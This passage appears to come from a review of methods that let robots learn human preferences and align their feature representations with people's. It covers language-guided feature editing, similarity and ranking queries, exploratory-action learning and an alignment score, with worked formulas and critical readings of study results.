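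Two other methods use language to filter out what doesn't matter. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether each type of object and each colour was relevant to an instruction, such as picking up "something to drink water out of". The robot then learned to imitate demonstrations from images that showed only the relevant objects. In a study, 18 people took significantly less time to check the model's list than to write one by hand (p < 0.001), and the robot needed fewer demonstrations than standard imitation methods did.

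Masked IRL, described earlier, similarly uses an instruction to mark which numbers in the state are relevant. Hwang and colleagues found that this also works with vague instructions if the language model can see the demonstration. Given only "Stay away" and a path that curved around the laptop, the model could work out what the person meant. On average, 76.4% of its clarifications included the right meaning. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers the model marked were irrelevant, though it marked every relevant one. Masked IRL can tolerate some errors because it only discourages the network from using the unmarked numbers. A version that deleted those numbers did poorly when it relied on the language model's marks.

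### When the preference is personal

These methods depend on what the language model has learned about what people usually want. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the model handles common preferences well but fails with personal or counterintuitive ones. Many people want coffee kept away from electronics, so a model can infer this preference from one remark about a laptop. It can't infer that an owner doesn't mind spills on an old phone but wants the robot to avoid a particular notebook.

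In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) let the robot ask in such cases. Their method looks for two demonstrations of the same instruction in which the person acts differently even though the scenes look the same after the robot filters out what it considers irrelevant. Something it filtered out must have mattered, unless the person was inconsistent. The language model suggests possible preferences and gives each a probability. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the person.

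The robot measures spread by entropy, with a threshold of 1.0. If two explanations have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is below the threshold, so the robot would accept the likelier one. If three explanations are equally likely, the entropy is above the threshold, so the robot would ask. In a check before the user study, entropy was significantly higher for personal preferences, such as a favourite food, than for common ones (p = 0.005).

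Twelve people then tried stating their preferences in words. They found this much less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of relevant features (p < 0.001 for both), and robots that asked about preferences did better than robots that guessed them. The researchers treated the lists these same people had edited as their true preferences, so the result shows that the robot could recover those lists from a sentence. It doesn't show whether the robot would have detected a personal preference that the model had wrongly classified as common with high confidence.

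### What is hard to put into words

Some preferences, such as the oval zone around a person, are easier to show than to describe. The FLEX researchers also expect that words won't be enough for tasks with fast movements or soft objects.

FLEX does not use the information a sentence contains about the weights. If someone says, "Stay even further away from the laptop," the model may correctly add no feature, because the robot already has one for the laptop. Any change then has to come from new demonstrations.

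Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, handle this by combining each push with the sentence that accompanies it. One language model marks the features that the sentence is about. Another suggests how much each weight should change, μ, and how confident it is. The robot treats the suggestion as a noisy measurement with variance σ², which is small when confidence is high. Finding the most probable new weight for each feature gives

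change in weight = (ΔΦ + μ/σ²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²)

Features count as rewards here. ΔΦ is how much the push changes the feature total. The value s² sets how freely a feature's weight can move, and is close to zero for features that the sentence isn't about.

Suppose ΔΦ = 1, s² = 1 and μ = 3. A clear sentence, with σ² = 0.25, raises the weight by 2.6, while a vague one, with σ² = 4, raises it by only 1.4, closer to the 1 that the push alone would cause. In simulated driving and robot tasks, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from pushes alone. QuickLAP works with a fixed list of features, so it complements FLEX but can't replace it.

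The generated code can use only the information the robot has about objects. FLEX can broaden "laptop" to "electronic" only because someone listed "electronic" as a property of both the laptop and the phone. GIFT likewise assumes that the robot has accurate descriptions of the objects around it. In a home, the robot would have to get these from its cameras, with the labelling errors described in the previous section. If the owner says, "Keep away from the wet painting," and the robot can't detect wetness, a language model can name the right feature but can't write code that computes it.

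### Is a language model's judgment better than a test of fit?

Before adding a feature, the robot has to decide whether its current ones are sufficient. FLEX asks a language model, which compares the person's words with the names of the features. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β, which compares the person's movement with the values of the features. Because they use different evidence, the two methods should fail in different situations:

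| Situation | Language model's judgment | β |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop feature is missing | Detects this and names the feature | Low, but doesn't show what is missing |
| A known feature happens to fit the push | Can detect the missing feature from the words | High, so the robot misses it |
| The laptop feature exists, but its code is wrong | Finds the name on the list and adds nothing | Low if the code can't explain the push |
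| The person pushes without speaking | Has nothing to judge | Works as usual |

Judging features by their names has a serious weakness. A feature called "distance to laptop" looks sufficient even if the function measures distance to the wrong object, or registers no difference beyond 40 cm when the owner wants the robot to stay 60 cm away. However, a sentence such as "not over my laptop" largely settles whether a feature is missing or the person just pushed clumsily, which β can't distinguish.

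The reliability of ADD and β is hard to compare. ADD's 8.6% error rate covers both wrong judgments and wrongly chosen features, and it comes from simple grid worlds with corrections the researchers wrote. In the recordings, β differed clearly on average between explained and unexplained pushes, but this doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push. Because β is a graded value, a designer can choose how cautious the robot should be, whereas FLEX gives only a yes or no, with no measure of doubt.

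ASQ, the method by Merker and colleagues described earlier, combines a language model with a statistical test to find neglected features. A robot could similarly combine words and movement when a feature is missing. If β was low after a push, the robot would ask the owner what was wrong, and a language model would turn the answer into a feature. The robot would then repeat the confidence check on the same push. If β stayed low, the new feature's code would probably be wrong even though its name was right, and the robot could ask the owner to show it what they meant.

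## What would it take to align a robot's whole representation with a person's?

A person can teach a robot to keep coffee away from laptops, then to hold cups upright, then to give people more room. Each lesson adds one feature, and it usually starts only after the robot has done something wrong. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2024), Bobu and colleagues treat all these missing features as one problem. They define a representation as the set of task aspects that an agent uses to judge behaviour. They argue that a robot's representation won't match a person's by chance, so the robot should try to match it directly as well as learn the task.

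### A score for alignment

The person and the robot observe the same scene through different senses. The person's observations, o_H, come from eyes and ears, while the robot's, o_R, come from cameras and joint sensors. Each agent condenses its observations into a list of numbers, φ_H(o_H) for the person and φ_R(o_R) for the robot. Bobu and colleagues define the alignment of the two lists as

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × dim(φ_R)

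F is a linear map, a table of constants that turns the robot's numbers into an estimate of the person's by multiplying and adding. The formula sums the error over all sequences of states and uses the map with the smallest total. The last term multiplies the length of the robot's list of numbers by λ, which the designer chooses. The score is never above zero, and higher is better.

The paper has four aims for a representation, and three of them correspond to parts of this formula. The robot should capture everything that matters to the person, and the error term grows when it doesn't. It should leave out what doesn't matter, because a network can come to rely on irrelevant quantities by coincidence, and the λ term penalizes every extra number. Teaching should take little effort, so F has to be linear. A robot could fit a linear map from a few scenes the person has scored, whereas a more flexible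 function might need many more.

The fourth aim, that people should be able to understand the representation, has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues say it takes almost no extra work. A robot with a good map can show the person scenes labelled with the robot's estimates of the person's own features, and the person can check whether the labels look right.

A linear map also suits robots that use weighted sums. Suppose the person's reward is w·φ_H, a weighted sum of their own features. If the map is exact, then

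w·φ_H = w·(Fᵀφ_R) = (Fw)·φ_R

so some weighted sum of the robot's features equals the person's reward. That is what the robot with only height and tilt lacked when its owner pushed the cup away from the laptop.

### Too few features or too many?

Suppose the person judges paths by two features, height and distance from the laptop. The two vary independently, and each is scaled to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. If the robot has no information about one of them, its map can do no better than always output 0 for that feature, which gives an average squared error of 1. The table uses averages, although the formula sums the errors.

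| The robot has | Average error | Numbers in its list | Score | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two features | 1 | 1 | −1 − λ | −1.05 | −1.2 |
| Both, plus ten irrelevant ones | 0 | 12 | −12λ | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Exactly the two | 0 | 2 | −2λ | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The exact match is best aligned at both settings, but the order of the other two robots changes. Their scores are equal when 1 + λ = 12λ, or λ = 1/11. The robot with twelve features is better aligned below that value, and the robot without a laptop feature is better aligned above it.

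Choosing λ means judging which mistake is worse. A robot that will get plenty of varied feedback can learn to give irrelevant features a weight near zero, which is a reason for a small λ. A robot that has to learn from a single push can't do that, which is a reason for a larger λ. But in this example λ has to stay below 1. Above 1, leaving out a feature raises the score overall, so a robot with no features gets the best score, −2.

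The right value of λ also depends on the units. If the errors are summed over 10,000 states, as in the original formula, the order flips at λ = 10,000/11, or about 909. Bobu and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 when they applied the score to their own earlier data, but they don't derive that value from how much harm an irrelevant feature does.

### Four kinds of representation

The same paper reviews more than 100 others and sorts the representations that robots learn into four kinds. None is aligned by default, and each requires human effort at some stage.

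| Representation | Does it contain what matters? | Size | Where the effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | Very large | Collecting varied examples of the task |
| Feature set | Only what someone has listed or taught | One number per feature | Listing features and teaching missing ones |
| Learned embedding | Depends on how the network was trained | Small, set by the designer | Designing training tasks or answering questions about the representation |
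| Graph | Only the objects and relations included | Links can grow with the square of the nodes | Building and maintaining the graph |

A robot that learns from raw input, as in deep IRL, skips the condensing step. It can need thousands of demonstrations per task to perform well in varied conditions. Some methods reduce this number by reusing data from many earlier tasks, but the designer then has to guess which tasks the robot will face, which is much like guessing its features.

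Feature sets are the lists described in earlier sections, and feature traces are one way to extend them. An embedding is also a short list of numbers, but a network learns all the numbers together, so no single one has to mean anything to a person. Designers often train embeddings without human input, for example by having the network reconstruct its input or predict what happens next. This takes no work from the user, but Bobu and colleagues warn that when the numbers match human concepts, it is mostly by coincidence. Graphs store facts such as "the mug is on the table" or break a task into subtasks. People can read graphs but have to supply most of their contents.

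The review concludes that more structure gives better alignment but takes more human work. Only three comparisons support this. In a 2022 study by Tucker and colleagues, embeddings trained with some human data were up to 60% better aligned than raw input. In the FERL experiments, features taught by an expert gave about a third of the error of raw input, while noisy features gave about the same error as raw input. The third comparison comes from the similarity method described next. None of the three includes graphs, and two are by the review's lead author.

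### Asking which movements are alike

People can often tell that two movements are alike without being able to name what they have in common. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to learn all the features at once. The robot shows three trajectories, and the person picks the two most similar. Two paths that stay low and far from the laptop should count as similar even if one goes left and the other right.

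The robot could instead ask which path the person prefers, but the answer can change from day to day. Someone carrying a full mug wants it far from the laptop. If the mug holds only an espresso, they may want it close to the laptop to keep the rest of the table clear. On another day they may not care, and that day's preferences would not train a network to represent the laptop at all. The similarity question is meant to reveal which features the person uses, separately from how much weight they give each one that day.

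A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. If the person picks A and B as the similar pair, the loss is

L = max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α, 0) + max(d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. Suppose α = 1 and the network currently gives d(A,B) = 4, d(A,C) = 1 and d(B,C) = 5. The first part is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the second is 4 − 5 + 1 = 0, so training mainly pulls A towards B and pushes it away from C. The loss reaches zero when C is further from both than they are from each other, by at least the margin.

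Bobu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world and on a simulated JACO arm. For the arm, the network reduced the 2,037 numbers describing each trajectory to six. The simulated person compared trajectories by four features: height, tilt, distance from the laptop and closeness to a person. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a linear map from its six outputs to those four features to see whether it had learned them. The map's error is the error term of the alignment score, measured here for a person whose representation is known.

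With 1,000 answers, the similarity method predicted the true features better than any alternative in both settings and led to more accurate rewards for 20 new preferences. The alternatives included an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, and networks trained on the same number of preference answers. On the arm, the similarity method did no better than a network with random parameters when it had only 100 answers. The networks trained on preferences also often did worse than the random network, probably because they had learned coincidences that they then had to unlearn.

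Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm, in a version with only two features, table height and laptop distance. The researchers trained one shared network on all 1,000 answers. It predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network (p < 0.0001). It also led to better predictions of each person's preferences (p = 0.0246), even when the researchers left that person's similarity answers out of the training (p = 0.0427). A new owner could therefore benefit from other people's earlier answers. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the researchers compared the method only with the random network.

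Some participants struggled when the two features suggested different answers. Suppose A and B are at the same height but at different distances from the laptop, while A and C are at the same distance but at different heights. Which pair seems more alike depends on how much each feature matters to the person, so the answer does include some information about the weights, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that they had almost "engineered" people's representations by explaining the two features beforehand, so the study can't show whether similarity questions would uncover features that nobody had mentioned.

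### Learning from ranked videos

The similarity method received exact positions as input. In *What Matters to You?* (2023), Tian, Xu and colleagues wanted a robot to learn from camera images, where the representation also has to separate objects from backgrounds, colours and the robot's own arm. They define alignment differently, following Sucholutsky and Griffiths in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023). For any three videos, an agent's representation determines whether the second or the third is closer to the first. Two agents are aligned to the extent that they agree on which is closer, across all triples.

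This definition needs no linear map and doesn't count dimensions, but it is stricter about scale. If a robot had the right two features but stretched height tenfold, a linear map could undo the stretching, so the alignment score would still be perfect. But the triples would change, because height would dominate the comparisons.

Tian and colleagues call their method Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL). The person ranks three videos from best to worst. The robot treats the best one, i, as a reference point and assumes that the second, j, is more similar to it than the third, k:

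P(i ≻ j ≻ k) = exp(−d(i,j)) / (exp(−d(i,j)) + exp(−d(i,k)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with distances in place of feature values. Training adjusts an image network to make the person's rankings as probable as possible.

The distance d between two videos comes from optimal transport, which pairs up their frames so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The reward comes from the same calculation, applied to the robot's video and one the person likes. Each of the robot's frames is penalized for its mismatch with the frames it is paired with. Because the method treats a video as a collection of frames, it ignores their order unless the images themselves show it.

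Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a network to predict the reward directly from people's comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with RLHF using 150 rankings from a simulated person who wanted a Franka arm to push two objects to a goal together, not one at a time. The arm succeeded about 70% of the time with RAPL, the same as with the true reward, and no more than about 10% of the time with RLHF or with any of the image networks that had no preference training. RAPL still reached about 45% with only 25 rankings. When the researchers added distracting objects and colours, the arm succeeded about 65% of the time with RAPL. The reward learned with RAPL also worked on a Kuka arm without new rankings.

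Only the reward came from images in these tests. The program controlling the arm received exact positions, so the task was easier than a fully visual one. RAPL also started from ten expert demonstrations, which the RLHF reward didn't use. The researchers partly controlled for this by giving several other image networks the same kind of reward, and those networks did badly too.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended RAPL to a real Franka arm and human rankings. The robot had learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, but it often did them in ways its user disliked, such as squeezing a bag of chips in the middle. For each task, the user ranked 20 sets of videos of the robot. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to produce 200 artificial ones for retraining the robot. Collecting 200 human rankings for one task would have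 taken about a day.

The user judged the result in 15 new arrangements of each task. The scores are the share of attempts that went the way the user wanted.

| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | RLHF, 20 rankings | RLHF, 60 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
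| Pick up a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two of the 15 attempts, so RAPL's apparent lead over the hand-labelled rankings on two tasks means little. RAPL's gains over RLHF with the same 20 rankings are larger and appear in all three tasks. The fork result is weaker. The person cared about both where the robot held the fork and how far it dropped it, and 20 rankings may not separate these preferences well.

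RAPL's representation depends on what the person currently wants. Ranking two videos shows which one the person prefers but not how their features differ. If a path that tilts the cup and a path that passes too close to the laptop are equally bad, the rankings might do little to train the network to distinguish them. That is fine for one task, but the robot would have trouble if the person later stopped caring about the laptop and still wanted the cup upright.

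### Learning from what people try out

Both methods require people to answer questions before the robot does anything useful for them. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) instead uses data from what people already do when they set up a robot: browse through what it can do, try the behaviours that look interesting and ignore the rest.

Their method, CLEA, uses the same two-part loss as the similarity method, but nobody has to pick a similar pair. The software forms triples from two behaviours that a person tried and one they ignored, or one they tried and two they ignored. It then trains the network to place the two from the same group closer together.

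Twenty-five people designed signals for a small wheeled robot called Kuri, which helped them find items in a room. For each of four messages, such as "I am searching", they chose a video for the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement from a collection of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. On average, each person tried about 73 behaviours, spending roughly nine seconds on each. Picking their favourite of three behaviours when asked took 27 seconds.

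The researchers then tested the features on 42 new people, who ranked sets of five behaviours. They used the four aims from the 2024 paper as their tests:

- For completeness, they measured how well a neural network could predict people's choices from the features.
- For simplicity, they measured how quickly a weighted sum of the features could learn a person's preference.
- For minimality, they repeated that test with only eight features.
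- For explainability, they measured how close a person's favourite behaviour was to an example from the first study, which the robot could show as an explanation.

Dennler and colleagues report that CLEA features did best on all four. With the weighted sum, some version of CLEA came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three types of signal and five feature counts. But CLEA had three chances to win each comparison because there were three versions of it, two of which also used an autoencoder's training loss. Comparing one kind of autoencoder with and without the exploratory data is more informative. Adding the data improved its score in 11 of the 15 comparisons, while CLEA alone beat that autoencoder in only six. So exploratory data seems to be a useful addition to automatic training, but not a replacement for it. On head movements, a random network also tied for first on completeness.

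People's browsing is a rough signal of what they care about. Someone may ignore a sound because its picture in the menu was uninformative, or try both a bark and a chime because they are curious about each. The loss would then pull the bark and the chime together, even though they differ in the way that matters to the person. Pooling many people's choices reduces some of this noise. Dennler and colleagues also expect the method to work less well once people are familiar with the robot, because they will have less reason to explore.

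### One named feature or a whole space?

These methods and feature traces ask for quite different amounts and kinds of input.

| Method | What the person does | Human data in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Moves the arm from more of one feature to less | Ten traces per feature |
| Similarity questions | Picks the two most alike of three movements | 1,000 answers from ten people, for two features |
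| RAPL on a real arm | Ranks videos by preference | 20 rankings per task, plus 100 demonstrations |
| CLEA | Browses and tries behaviours | About 1,800 tries by 25 people |

When the owner can identify a single gap, adding a named feature takes less effort than aligning the whole representation, and it leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. In the alignment score, a good new feature removes one source of error and adds the penalty λ once. The owner can check the feature on a map, delete it, or broaden it in words, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*.

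Learning a whole space makes more sense when people can't name what they care about, such as how friendly a head movement looks, or when many owners can share the work of teaching. But an embedding with six outputs has no single number for the laptop that an owner could inspect. And if the shared data leaves out a preference unique to one household, the owner still has to teach it separately. A manufacturer could combine the two approaches by learning a shared space first and letting owners add named features to it, though none of these studies tested that.

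Sometimes the robot has all the right features and needs to learn which ones to ignore. For this, Peng and colleagues use pragmatic feature preferences, the mushroom method mentioned earlier. They assume that any feature a person doesn't mention when explaining a choice is irrelevant to it.

Suppose an owner prefers path A, which stays 40 cm from the laptop at a height of 50 cm, to path B, which stays 10 cm from the laptop at a height of 30 cm. If the reward is a weighted sum, this shows that

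30 θ_laptop + 20 θ_height > 0

Here the weights count as rewards per centimetre. The robot might conclude that the owner likes high paths. But if the owner says that only the laptop mattered, the method swaps the two heights and assumes that the answer would stay the same:

30 θ_laptop − 20 θ_height > 0

Together, the two inequalities mean that θ_laptop is positive and that the height difference can't outweigh the laptop difference in either direction. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons. The swaps use only values from the two examples, so if both cups are upright and the owner doesn't mention tilt, swapping the tilts changes nothing, and the robot doesn't wrongly learn that tilt never matters.

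The method can also ask which example is better on each feature separately. The training loss then combines both kinds of answer:

L = (1 − β) × L_examples + β × L_features

In this formula, β is a mixing weight, which Peng and colleagues set to 0.5, and does not represent the robot's confidence. In simulations with six mushroom features, the method helped most when only one feature mattered. It also worked with descriptions people wrote about flights, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

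In the study with 36 people, three groups of 12 each answered 30 questions in one format. Rating every feature took significantly longer than plain comparisons (p = 0.03), but describing only the important features did not (p = 0.41). With groups this small, the second result doesn't rule out a moderate increase in time. Participants also worked from reward functions that the researchers gave them, so they knew exactly which features mattered. The method needs a known list of features and a reward that is a sum over them, so it can remove features from a representation but can't add new ones.

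### Can anyone measure a person's representation?

The alignment score compares the robot's representation with the person's, but nobody can read the person's. Bobu and colleagues say they have no practical way to solve their formula, but they defend it as a way to compare methods and spot gaps. For example, its λ term connects the problem to existing research on compressing representations. Tian and colleagues likewise call an exact solution to their version impossible, because the human representation is unavailable and the set of triples is infinite.

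The experiments either replace the person with a formula or test only the robot's resulting behaviour, and neither approach quite measures alignment. Using a formula tests whether a method can recover a representation that the researchers wrote down. When only behaviour is tested, a robot with the wrong representation can still behave well in the situations tried, as the example of the laptop in the middle of the desk showed.

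Cognitive scientists have indirect ways to compare representations, and recent work applies them to AI models. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) had people and vision-language models judge the same 100 pairs of stimuli under 18 task conditions. It measured how often their answers agreed and used representational similarity analysis to test whether tasks that draw similar responses from people also draw similar responses from the model. The researchers also split the 20 people into two groups of ten to estimate how closely humans agree with each other. A robotics study could do the same with movements to estimate how much alignment it is reasonable to expect. The answers would still only narrow down the possible representations, not identify a single one.

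Other measures don't use the person's representation. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) scores how well a model's image and text representations match a robot's movements. The score is higher when episodes with similar representations also involve similar motions. It correlated with task success across three model families, more closely than tests of visual question answering or video quality did. This could help engineers choose a model before testing it on a robot. But task success can miss what a person cares about, since a robot can successfully carry coffee across a desk while passing over the laptop each time.

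The formula also assumes that the person's representation is fixed, but people may work out what they care about while they teach. Dennler and colleagues build on this idea, since exploring only makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know what the robot can do or what they want from it. If an owner notices halfway through 100 questions that noise matters, their early answers describe a representation they no longer use. A method that weights all the answers equally will then learn a mixture of the old and new representations.

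Bobu and colleagues partly address this by proposing that the person and the robot develop a shared representation by taking turns learning from each other. The robot might see a useful tool that is hidden from the person, or know how to use one that the person doesn't recognize, and it would then teach the person about it. However, this proposal fits poorly with their score, which treats the tool as an irrelevant feature and penalizes the robot by λ for representing it until the person has learned about it.

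People also differ from one another. Bobu and colleagues suggest aligning a robot that has several users with the union of their representations, with each person's separately, or with the union first and then each person's. The union can get large. If ten people share two features and each has one more of their own, the union has 12, of which nine are irrelevant to any given person. The similarity method and CLEA are close to the third option, since they learn a shared space and then a separate reward for each person. The similarity study doesn't test how well its method handles people with different features, because every participant learned about the same two. CLEA's study is a better test of this, since its 42 new participants had their own preferences.

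Requiring a linear map is also demanding. Suppose a robot records how far its hand is to the left or right of the laptop, x, and how far in front or behind, y. The person thinks in terms of distance, √(x² + y²). The robot can calculate the distance from x and y, but if its positions are spread evenly around the laptop, no linear map from x and y predicts it any better than a constant would. The robot therefore scores the same as one that knows nothing about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues would reply that this is intended, because the robot would need many labelled examples to learn the distance. They also cite experiments in which linear maps were a good stand-in for ease of learning. The requirement seems reasonable for a robot that learns only weights, but a robot with a small neural network could learn the distance from x and y quite easily.

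Requiring only a linear map is also too lenient in one respect. A robot whose two numbers are "height plus laptop distance" and "height minus laptop distance" gets the same perfect score as one that represents height and distance separately, since adding and subtracting the numbers recovers both. But a person would find either number confusing. The robot would need to know the map to explain its numbers in the person's terms. To learn the map, it would need the person to score some scenes on their own features, so the person would have to be able to name those features.

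Sucholutsky and Griffiths noted in 2023 that few studies had tested whether better alignment leads to better behaviour, and that many relied on intuition. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a framework for cognitive science, neuroscience and AI, also lists this as an open question. The robot experiments give some evidence that it does, since the similarity method improved both the match with the true features and the predictions of people's preferences. They don't show how much alignment is enough. A robot whose representation of the laptop is slightly wrong everywhere may score worse than one whose representation is wrong only in the few centimetres above the keyboard, yet be safer when carrying a cup of coffee.
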